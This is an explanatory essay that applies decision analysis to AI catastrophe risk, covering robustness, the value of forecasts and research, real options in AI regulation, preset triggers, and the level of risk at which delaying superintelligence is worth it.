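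The ranking depends on the minimum gain the funder needs. If that minimum is 25, the modest programme has no margin for error and the strong one has a little, so the strong programme is more robust. The ranking changes at a minimum gain of 20, which both programmes deliver when the probability is 25%.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is the method's most persistent critic. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he argues that under severe uncertainty the best estimate is probably poor, so the analysis should not focus on the area around it. He also proves that robustness does not depend on the size of the whole region of uncertainty. The modest programme's factor of 2 would be the same whether the probability could range from 0.1% to 90% or only from 10% to 40%. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets. With one set of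 estimated returns, the most robust plan puts 60% in the first asset. With another set, it puts in 50% and is almost twice as robust. Sniedovich asks why an investor who trusts neither set should prefer one plan to the other.

Another objection is that the method ignores how likely each departure is. A fourfold error in effectiveness counts the same as a fourfold error in the forecast, even if one is much more likely. Some users respond by asking whether a given departure is plausible. According to extracts on the critical web page *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes, Barry and colleagues argue in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory* (2013) that this is inconsistent, because the theory's premise is that nothing can be said about likelihood.

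Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis isn't confined to the area around the estimate, because the set of departures keeps expanding, usually without limit. The theory makes no claim about likelihoods because it is meant for people who don't know them. Ben-Haim also argues that, under certain conditions, the more robust action is also more likely to succeed, so a decision-maker can improve the chance of success without knowing any probabilities, but accepts that these conditions are strict and that a more robust action can be less likely to succeed.

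The conditions hold in the example with a minimum gain of 10. Only the forecast is uncertain, and the modest programme succeeds at any probability above 15%, while the strong one needs at least 20%. So the modest programme is at least as likely to succeed, however poor the original estimate was.

With two uncertain inputs, ranking options by robustness can give the wrong order. Suppose a lobbying campaign fails if its effectiveness is less than half the estimate, while a well-tested security upgrade fails if the risk is less than two-thirds of the forecast. The campaign's robustness is a factor of 2 and the upgrade's is 1.5. But if the campaign's effectiveness is a guess and the risk forecast is based on good data, the campaign may well be more likely to fail. Even rough probabilities of failure are then better than none.

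### Experts who disagree

Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 60%, so their odds differ by a factor of more than 70. A small programme costs 1 and averts a tenth of the 1,000 that a catastrophe would destroy, so it breaks even at a 1% chance. If the only choice is whether to buy the programme, both experts should buy it, since its net expected benefit is 1 at 2% and 59 at 60%. They don't need to settle their disagreement first.

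The experts may no longer agree if the options or the estimates change. If the strong programme is also available, it becomes a better choice than the small one above a probability of 29%, so the expert at 60% should prefer it. If the small programme turns out to avert only a thirtieth of the loss, its break-even probability rises to 3%, and the expert at 2% should no longer buy it.

Two other experts put the risk at 4% and 6%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the likely error in either forecast. Yet if the choice is between the modest programme and doing nothing, the expert at 4% should do nothing and the expert at 6% should buy the programme. Each would expect to lose only 1 by accepting the other's choice. A funder who trusts them equally would forecast 5%, at which the two actions are equally good.

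## What a sharper forecast is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. To calculate it, the funder finds the best choice for each forecast the research might produce, averages the values of those choices, and subtracts the value of the best choice today. The result is the most the funder should pay for the research.

Suppose the forecast is 20% and the modest programme is the only one on offer. A year of research has a one-in-four chance of lowering the forecast to 10%, an even chance of leaving it at 20% and a one-in-four chance of raising it to 30%. The programme would then be worth 5, 15 or 25, so the funder would buy it whatever the research found. Its average value is 15, the same as today, so the research is worth nothing, even though it has an even chance of moving the forecast by 10 points.

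If the funder can also choose the strong programme, the same research is worth 1.25. At 30% the strong programme is worth 30 and the modest one 25, so the research has a one-in-four chance of gaining the funder 5. At 10% and 20% the modest programme is still the best choice.

In another case, the funder is again considering only the modest programme, and research has a one-in-ten chance of lowering the forecast to 2% and otherwise raises it to 22%. At 2%, the programme would cost 5 and avert an expected loss of only 2, so dropping it would save 3. The research is worth a tenth of that, or 0.3, which would add 2% to the funder's expected net gain of 15.

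On the programmes' graph, the upper edge is straight between break-even points and bends upward at each one. The average value after the research equals today's value if all the possible forecasts lie on the same straight stretch, and is higher if they lie on both sides of a bend. Apart from the price of the research, the funder cannot lose on average, because they are free to ignore the new information. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives this result in general form.

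### Better odds and perfect information

With perfect information, the funder would know whether the catastrophe is coming. Suppose only the modest programme is on offer. There is an 80% chance the funder would learn that no catastrophe is coming and save the programme's cost of 5. In the other 20% of cases, the funder would buy the programme as planned. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 = 4.

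Finding out whether the risk is 10% or 30% can be worthless, because both are above the break-even probability of 5% and so lead to the same decision. It can still be valuable to learn whether the catastrophe will happen, since perfect information would move the forecast to 0% or 100%, and 0% is below the break-even probability.

If the forecast p is above the break-even probability, perfect information is worth (1 − p)C, the chance that the programme isn't needed times its cost. Below the break-even probability, it is worth p(eL − C), the chance that the programme is needed times its net benefit. Perfect information is worth the most at the break-even probability, where the two formulas are equal, and for the modest programme that maximum is 4.75. If the strong programme is also on offer and the forecast is 20%, perfect information is worth 19, because a funder who knew the catastrophe was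 coming would buy the strong programme and gain 170 instead of 95.

The funder can't buy perfect information about an AI catastrophe, but its value is an upper limit on what any research into the question could be worth. Health economists use the same limit. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, for example, calculates it for a Swedish app to find the point beyond which further studies would cost more than they could be worth. The limit can be far higher than the value of the actual research. Here, perfect information is worth 4, but the research that might produce a forecast of 10%, 20% or 30% is worth nothing.

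The method also works for inputs other than the forecast. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of learning every uncertain input, learning just one, and collecting a particular set of data. Suppose the modest programme's effectiveness is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which averages to the usual 10%. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the programme would lose 3 if its effectiveness were 1%, so this funder should pay up to 1.5 for a conclusive test of the programme beforehand. It should pay nothing for research that would leave the forecast between 10% and 30%. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly writes that decision-makers often get the most help from forecasts of how much a safeguard would reduce a risk.

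Two pieces of research can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose instead that the programme's effectiveness is equally likely to be 4% or 16%. Finding out which is correct is worth nothing on its own, because at a 20% risk the programme repays its cost either way. The research into the risk is also worth nothing on its own. But a funder who learned that the risk is 10% and the effectiveness is 4% would drop the programme and save 1. The chance of that is one in eight, so the two pieces of research together are worth 0.125. *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives conditions under which this happens.

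### A formula for many possible revisions

Research could usually leave the forecast at many values, not just two or three. If its movement roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the value of the research in a choice between two actions has a simple formula:

value of information = k × σ × N(d)

N(d) = φ(d) − d × Φ(−d)

The slope, k, is how much the difference in value between the two actions changes for each percentage point of risk. The symbol σ is the standard deviation of the forecast's movement, in percentage points, and d is the distance from today's forecast to the break-even point, in standard deviations. N is the unit normal loss function, in which φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d and Φ(−d) is the chance of a result more than d standard deviations below the average. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive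 Problem* (Bickel, 2008) traces the formula to Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work. Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) is a standard text on the subject.

For each percentage point, the strong programme's value rises by 1 more than the modest programme's, so k is 1. The table assumes research with a standard deviation of 5 points and varies today's forecast.

| Today's forecast | Distance from the 25% break-even point | N(d) | Value of the research |
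|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 standard deviations | 0.399 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.083 | 0.42 |
| 35% | 2 | 0.0085 | 0.042 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

The same research is worth about a thousand times as much when the forecast is at the break-even point as when it is three standard deviations away. The gain is the same whether the forecast is above or below the break-even point, so a funder whose forecast is 20% also gains 0.42. Strictly, that funder should also count the chance of the forecast falling below the other break-even point of 5%, but that point is three standard deviations away and adds only 0.002. If the research were more powerful, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, both break-even points would be fewer standard deviations away and the total gain would rise to 1.2, nearly three times as much.

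σ is easy to get wrong because it measures how far this particular research is likely to move the forecast, which may be much less than the spread of expert opinion. In Bickel's example, an oil company that cares only about average profit is deciding whether to drill a well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value, so it would move the company's estimate by a standard deviation of only $10 million. Breaking even is then a full standard deviation away, and the formula values the survey at $0.83 million, less than half its price. Using $20 million for σ would instead give $3.96 million, which is the value of perfect information. Halving that to account for the correlation would still give about $2 million, enough to make the survey look worth buying.

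Bickel cites a 1981 proof by Hilton that adding an option can raise or lower the value of information. Adding the strong programme raised the value of research from 0 to 1.25. But if the funder could buy a programme that cost 1 and averted 25% of the loss, it would be the best choice at any probability above 0.4%. Research that might return 2% or 30% would then be worth nothing, because the funder would choose that programme either way.

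### Choosing how much to spend

Many decisions, such as how much to spend on safety, have no break-even point because the best choice shifts gradually with the forecast.

Suppose the funder can buy any level of effectiveness, e, for a cost of 500e². Averting 10% of the loss costs 5, as the modest programme does, while averting 20% costs 20 and averting 30% costs 45. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the net gain is

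1,000pe − 500e²

The net gain is greatest when e equals p. At a 20% risk, the funder should pay 20 to avert 20% of the expected loss of 200, for a net gain of 20. A funder who plans for a probability q when the right figure is p loses 500(p − q)² compared with the best plan. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, an error of 1 percentage point loses 0.05, 2 points lose 0.2, and 10 points lose 5.

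Spending slightly too much or too little does little harm because, at the best level of spending, the last dollar averts about a dollar of expected loss. The same is true near the best point of any smooth curve, although losses grow faster the more sharply the curve bends. But if the programme only works above some minimum size, a small cut could destroy most of the benefit.

The research that might return 10%, 20% or 30% is worth 2.5 to this funder. That is 500 times the forecast's variance, which is the average squared distance it moves, so research that moved the forecast half as far would be worth a quarter as much. Perfect information would be worth 80, since the funder would spend nothing if no catastrophe were coming and 500 to avert all of it otherwise. Bickel notes that when losses grow with the square of the error and the research result predicts the outcome linearly, the value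 of imperfect information as a share of the value of perfect information equals the squared correlation between the result and the outcome. Here that share is about 3%.

### When a forecast far from the break-even point is still worth improving

Even a small chance of changing a very large decision can justify the cost of research. In the funder's example, the research valued at 0.3 is worth $300 million if the units are billions of dollars, but only $300,000 if they are millions, which might not cover its cost. In *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, a commenter gives the example of the Future Fund, a grant-maker that might have moved almost all its spending to AI if it had concluded that the risk was very high. Better forecasts of AI timelines can be worth as much to a funder choosing between near-term and long-term work.

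A larger catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a forecast more valuable. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the modest programme's break-even probability would fall to 0.5%. The research that might return an estimate of 2% would be worth nothing, because the funder would buy the programme anyway.

The normal formula is also inaccurate when the forecast usually moves a little but occasionally moves a long way. The research that returns 2% or 22% has a standard deviation of 6 points, so the break-even point is 2.5 standard deviations away. Its value under the formula is 0.012, but its true value is 0.3, 25 times as much, all from the one case in ten where the forecast falls to 2%. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the general point that, when extreme results are more common than a bell curve allows, most of the information is in the rare large deviations. In that case,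 years of small revisions are weak evidence that the next one will be small.

Fat tails are not always a reason to wait for more research. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) warns of a "delay fallacy", the idea that we should put off a decision because waiting would teach us more. Extreme events are rare, and by the time one provides the missing evidence, it may be too late to act. The argument applies only to systemic risks whose damage can multiply. It also concerns fat tails in the size of losses, while the funder's research involves fat tails in how far a forecast moves.

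Many people can use the same forecast. Suppose forty funders each have a programme whose value rises by 1 for every percentage point of risk, with break-even probabilities of 1%, 2% and so on up to 40%. The research that might return 10%, 20% or 30% is worth nothing to the funder whose break-even is 5%, and 2.5 to the funder whose break-even is 20%, who gains the most. Across all forty it is worth 25. If it cost 10, no funder would buy it alone, even though it would be worth two and a half times its cost to the group.

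This is the main argument for publishing forecasts as a public service, but people disagree about how well that has worked. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimates that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money, has spent nearly 100 million dollars on forecasting. The essay argues that this spending has demonstrably improved few decisions, and mocks the satisfaction of correcting a market from 57% to 53%. That correction could change a choice only for someone whose break-even point is between those figures, and even that person would gain little.

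The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replies that forecasts have influenced careers, grants and AI companies' safety policies, but that most of the details are confidential. One public example is a tournament whose forecasters expected most existing AI benchmarks to be solved within a few years. According to the reply, this forecast partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Much of the other public evidence is citations, which show that people read a forecast but not that it changed what they did.

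A funder may also want a forecast in order to change someone else's mind. Suppose a second donor could buy another programme like the modest one but puts the risk at 4%, just under the break-even point. A survey of experts has a one-in-four chance of raising that donor's forecast to 10% and would otherwise lower it to 2%. At the first funder's forecast of 20%, a second programme is worth 15, so the survey is worth 3.75 to the first funder, even though no result would change that funder's own decision. This gives the first funder a reason to publish only alarming results, so a sceptical donor may want a promise to publish whatever the result.

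### The conditional-trees study

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would tell forecasters the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of the risk. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

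Eight superforecasters then narrowed the list, spending about a minute on each question. For each remaining question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered the same questions for parts of the list. On average, the superforecasters estimated the extinction risk at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the average share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove. A question about an event that would change the forecast dramatically but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. The table gives some of the results.

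| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that experts consider aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2030, AI passes a particular version of the Turing test (a popular question on a forecasting site) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

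The researchers also had the superforecasters rate ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). The popular questions were at a disadvantage because nobody had written them to be informative about extinction.

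The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, and single respondents produced some of the highest scores. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of money, elections, housing or jobs by 2030, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That person's score for the question was 25%, which accounts for most of the group's average. The experts found questions due in 2050 or 2070 far more informative than those due by 2030, but the longer-term questions will be answered too late for most current decisions.

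### Changes of belief and changes of decision

McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures how far beliefs are likely to move. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when the chance is 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score is the expected fall in entropy, divided by the entropy before the question is answered. The formula does not include actions, costs or a break-even point. In the next table, the two kinds of imperfect research get almost the same score but are worth very different amounts to the funder.

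| Research may move a 20% forecast to | Expected fall in entropy | Value with the modest programme only | Value with both programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% or 30% | 0.023 bits | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2% or 22% | 0.024 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.722 bits | 4 | 19 |

The second kind of research is more valuable when only the modest programme is on offer, but the first is more valuable when both programmes are. The entropy score cannot reflect this. It also cannot show that, for the superforecaster with the 25% score, the answer would be worth only 0.025 (a 0.5% chance of gaining 5) in deciding whether to buy the modest programme.

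Both measures have a long history. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) credits Lindley with applying the entropy measure to experiments and DeGroot with extending it to arbitrary losses. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) explains that the general method gives entropy when the loss is the logarithmic penalty used to score forecasts. The study's measure is therefore right for someone whose only decision is which probability to announce. It is also useful for choosing questions before anyone knows which decisions they will inform, or for finding out why people disagree. A funder with a list of programmes should use the study's forecasts but recalculate their value with the programmes' own costs and benefits.

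Later work has tried to automate the search for informative questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to propose one sub-question for each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far the market price moved when the answer to each sub-question became known. The average movement was 0.016 bits for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.007 bits at a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 bits at the most informative moment, picked with hindsight. The test was retrospective, so it excluded the newest models, which might already have known the answers.

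The exact wording of a question mattered a great deal. Two models generated questions bearing on whether thieves would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. One question, whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, scored 0.135 bits. The other, whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged, scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days after the arrests, which had already moved the market. Like the conditional-trees study, CruxBench measures changes in belief, not changes in decisions.

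Both approaches need someone to predict which answers will matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this, using 15 public forecasting questions and 59 basketball games. The researchers asked models which facts their forecasts would depend on, then generated many forecasts and identified the facts on which those forecasts disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists would have. People may be better at this than models, but there is some reason to doubt it. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in a follow-up to the conditional-trees study raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, years before the first of its questions was due to be answered.

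## How the option to wait moves the break-even point

The break-even probabilities so far compare acting now with never acting, which is rarely the actual choice. A government that doesn't adopt a rule this year can usually adopt it next year, when it may know more. This ability to act later, without any obligation to do so, is called a real option. It raises the break-even probability for acting now, because adopting the rule today means deciding without next year's evidence.

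### A rule that could wait a year

Suppose a rule, like the modest safety programme, costs 5 and would reduce a loss of 1,000 by a tenth. Nobody knows whether the danger is real, but conclusive evidence will arrive in a year, and the government could adopt the rule then at the same price. If the danger is real, there is a 10% chance that the harm occurs before the evidence arrives, and a rule adopted after that would not help.

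At a 20% chance that the danger is real, adopting the rule now is worth 15 and waiting is worth 17.1. If the government waits, there is an 18% chance that the danger is real and the harm doesn't come during the wait, in which case the government adopts the rule and gains 95. Otherwise, waiting is worth nothing. So the government should wait, even though 20% is four times the now-or-never threshold of 5%. Waiting saves 4 on average by avoiding a needless rule, and loses 1.9 on average because the harm may come first.

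Call the chance of the harm coming first q, and let B and H be the net benefit and net harm from the medical formula, here 95 and 5. Compared with waiting, acting now gains B if the danger is real and the harm comes first, and loses H if there is no danger. The two choices are equally good when pqB = (1 − p)H, which gives

p* = H / (H + qB)

The only difference from the medical formula is that q multiplies the benefit. If q is 100%, waiting is no better than never acting, and the threshold is 5% again. If q is 10%, the threshold is 34%.

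So far, a needless rule wastes the full 5. Suppose instead that the government could repeal the rule after a year and lose only 1, while a rule that proved necessary would still cost 5 in total. H then falls to 1.

| Chance that the harm comes before the evidence | Threshold for a permanent rule | Threshold for a rule the government can repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always wait | Always wait |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |
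| 10% | 34% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 1% |

The harder a rule is to undo, the more probable the danger must be to justify adopting it now, but this threshold falls as the harm becomes more likely to arrive during the wait. A rule that is easy to repeal can be worth adopting at a probability below 5%, because adopting it by mistake does little harm.

The table also assumes that the harm is permanent. If a rule adopted after the harm could still recover half of its benefit, waiting would lose half as much, which has the same effect on the threshold as halving q. With a permanent rule and a 20% chance of the harm coming first, the threshold would rise from 21% to 34%. A late rule might let a government recover some of the losses from a wave of AI-assisted fraud, but none from extinction.

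The evidence may also fail to arrive. In the original example, if the government waits a year, learns nothing and then adopts the rule anyway, its expected gain is 13.1, less than the 15 from adopting it at once. Waiting is better only if the evidence has at least a 48% chance of arriving on time.

*Metis AI* (2026) traces these ideas to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 gave the name "quasi-option value" to the benefit of keeping a choice open while information arrives. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, which gives up the chance to exercise it later. *Metis AI* adds that standard expected-value calculations undervalue this flexibility. That is true of calculations that leave out the option to wait, but the calculation above includes it and needs no other correction.

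Climate policy has the same two kinds of irreversibility, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is worth more if learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon.

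*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites three requirements for a delay to count as a real option: a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to make. A government doesn't meet the first if it expects a deadlocked legislature next year, or the second if waiting risks extinction. The study also models a middle course, in which a firm pays for a small pilot to learn whether full deployment would be profitable. A government could use a temporary or small-scale rule in the same way, provided the rule produced useful evidence.

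### Real options in impact assessments

Governments often judge a proposed rule by its net present value, which is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, with later amounts discounted. *Primary and secondary legislation* (Cave and Gibson, 2023) argues that this test is wrong for many British laws because it treats the government as passive once a law has passed. Many Acts of Parliament give ministers a power to make detailed rules later, and ministers can decide whether to use it after seeing more evidence. Cave and Gibson both served on the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, and Gibson chaired it, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

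In Cave and Gibson's example, a proposal costs £125 million and will produce benefits of either £200 million or £80 million a year later, with equal probability. To value those benefits today, they imagine a share that costs £120 now and will be worth either £200 or £80 in the same circumstances. A million shares would match the proposal's benefits, so the benefits are worth £120 million today. The net present value is minus £5 million, so the government should reject the proposal.

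Now suppose Parliament passes a law that lets ministers adopt the proposal next year, once they know which case they are in. They would gain £75 million in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. An investor could get the same results by buying 625,000 of the shares for £75 million, borrowing £47.62 million of it at 5%. In the good case, the shares would be worth £125 million and the investor would owe £50 million. In the bad case, the shares would be worth only the £50 million owed. The investor has to put in the remaining £27.38 million, so the power to decide later is worth £27.38 million.

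About £6 million of the improvement comes from paying the £125 million a year later, and the other £26 million from being able to say no in the bad case.

Cave and Gibson recommend this approach when a rule's results are uncertain, its timing is flexible and decisions are hard to reverse. They also recommend it when a single discount rate would be misleading. Such a rate combines the preference for having money sooner with an adjustment for risk, and doesn't account for how early steps reduce that risk. In their example, the implied rate is 16.7% for the proposal adopted today, but about 37% for the option to adopt it later. They make a similar complaint about break-even models, which is fair when the only alternative to adopting a rule now is never adopting it.

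The example favours waiting, because the evidence is free and conclusive and no harm can occur in the meantime. It also relies on an asset that rises and falls with the proposal's benefits, and no such asset exists for an AI catastrophe. Cave and Gibson say analysts can treat the decision itself as if it were a traded asset. But analysts would still need a starting value, which for an AI rule depends on someone's estimate of the catastrophe probability.

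Leaving decisions to ministers also reduces scrutiny. About 80% of the rules they make under such powers become law unless either House of Parliament objects, and the House of Commons last blocked one in 1979.

### What AI regulators could lose by waiting

Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, uses real options to argue against passing AI bills now. A regulator that waits can see where problems arise and respond to them, while a hasty law may address the wrong ones. In the meantime, the United States has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products.

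This argument depends on bad rules being hard to undo, which Rinehart implies but doesn't try to show. It also depends on the evidence arriving in time. That is plausible for harms such as consumer fraud, which appear gradually and which existing law can partly repair. Rinehart extends the argument to existential risk, where "detection is more important than prevention". But detecting such a danger helps only if enough time remains to stop it, and the post gives no reason to expect that.

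Winter and Bullock (2026) agree in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid strict rules for now, and they argue that rules are hard to undo. Regulatory systems tend to persist, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They cite, among other examples, a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

But Winter and Bullock think lost time is hard to recover too. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to act on the evidence. They therefore want governments to begin now with reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model evaluations and better pay for technical staff.

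To calculate the value of preparing in the two-period example, suppose an unprepared government would respond so slowly that the chance of the harm coming first was 40% instead of 10%. At a 20% chance of danger, waiting unprepared would be worth only 11.4, so the government should adopt the rule now and gain 15. Preparing raises the value of waiting to 17.1, which is 2.1 more than adopting the rule now, so preparing is worth up to 2.1. At a 4% chance of danger, adopting the rule now would lose 1, but preparing would still be worth 1.1, because it raises the value of waiting from 2.3 to 3.4. Someone who thinks the risk is too low to justify a rule can still have good reason to pay for the capacity to make one.

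Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on such capacity, because even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it. But spending with a 5% chance of success breaks even only if success is worth 20 times the cost.

They also consider the objection that regulators with more power will use it too soon, and answer that elected officials should supervise them. If that supervision failed, the government would in effect adopt the rule early, at whatever probability its officials found alarming.

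Doing nothing is different from forbidding others to act. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress would have struggled to reverse it. The ban would have removed the option to regulate at state level without replacing it with any federal rule.

### When adopting AI is the irreversible step

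AI, like rules, may be hard to undo. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gans (2024) examines calls to regulate AI before its harms are known, on the grounds that society may find it hard to scale back later. The paper gives the examples of petrol cars and light-water nuclear reactors, which became so established that switching to alternatives was difficult.

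Gans's model has two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. People discover the harm only by using a technology, and any warning comes before they choose again. Making companies pay for harm afterwards works at least as well as taxing a technology known to be harmful. The tax works at least as well as banning the technology's use, which works better than banning research.

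However, companies in the model can switch technologies freely in the second period, and Gans leaves irreversible adoption to future work. The harm is also moderate enough that a harmful technology is still worth using if it improves sufficiently. Gans accepts that the case for bans is stronger when the harm is larger. The ranking is therefore of little use for judging a catastrophe that nobody could reverse or pay for.

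Irreversibility does enter a simpler model by Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each of two periods, d the damage in each period if AI proves harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. Full adoption in the first period is best up to these probabilities of harm:

if society can reverse it: (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

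if society cannot reverse it: b / ((1 + δ)d − δb)

Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. With only one period, adoption breaks even at a 25% chance of harm. A second period raises the limit to 39% if adoption is reversible, because using AI shows whether it is harmful and society can then stop. If adoption is irreversible, the limit falls to 15%, because society would be stuck with any harm it discovered. Just above 15%, partial adoption is best at first.

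These results depend on how people learn about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Gans points out that in their model the evidence arrives over time regardless of adoption, so slowing adoption doesn't slow learning. If people can learn only by using AI, a rule that prevents its use also prevents them from discovering that the rule was unnecessary. But using AI is a poor way to learn about extinction risk, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself.

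### Triggers set in advance

A government can also wait but commit now to act if a risk estimate passes a set level. For a British enabling law, Cave and Gibson propose that the impact assessment state the conditions that should bring a later rule into force, so that businesses know what to expect. The difficulty is making sure the trigger works when the time comes.

In the two-period example, with a 20% chance of danger and a 10% chance of the harm coming first, a perfect trigger is worth 17.1. If the trigger misses a fifth of the real dangers that could still be stopped, or detects that fifth too late, it is worth only 13.7, and the government should have adopted the rule at once, which is worth 15. The trigger must catch at least 88% of those dangers in time to match the value of adopting the rule at once.

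Lowering X catches more of the dangers that can still be stopped but causes more false alarms. Suppose a lower X catches 95% of these dangers but also sets off the trigger in a fifth of the cases where there is no danger. The trigger is then worth 15.4, slightly more than acting now. X should be well below the level at which everyone would be convinced, because a missed danger loses 95 and a false alarm loses only 5.

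X also has to leave time for the response. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a limit on the monthly chance of catastrophe from a company's AI. Outside assessors would have to estimate that chance. In one scenario, based on a forecasting group's judgments, the risk from the most advanced model would exceed the limit by a factor of 57 without safety research. Bringing the risk down would take at least 17 months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to the problem. Pausing after the risk has passed the limit can't undo the breach.

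A trigger based on something easier to measure can quickly go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Winter and Bullock recount that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than 6 million dollars. They would let an agency update such definitions because amending a statute takes too long.

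If officials can move a threshold in response to evidence, they can also move it under pressure. In the example, even a trigger that never missed a danger would be worse than acting now if there were more than a 12% chance that officials would raise X or ignore it. Good news, as well as lobbying, may tempt them to do so. Gans notes in a footnote to the model of competing technologies that a government might lift a ban if further research made the banned technology worth using despite its harm. Companies that expected this would have a reason to continue the research.

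*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a cap on how much a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives from use or simply as time passes. The paper proves that, in its model, this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. But the model assumes that the regulator always acts in society's interest, so the proof doesn't cover a regulator that gives in to lobbying.

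## The level of catastrophe risk at which delaying AI is worth it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk would be worth accepting for the sake of people alive today. He first compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once.

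If the probability of catastrophe is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%. At a 90% risk the average is still 140 years, although the most likely outcome is that everyone gets none.

The general formula uses the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₀, and after a successful launch, m₁. If that chance never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by it, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5% a year and 1,400 years to 0.07%. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good life is before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

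x < 1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀)

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the threshold is 33% if life expectancy rises only to 60 years, and 67% if those years are also twice as good as life now. At 1,400 years, doubling the quality of life raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

### Launching now or later

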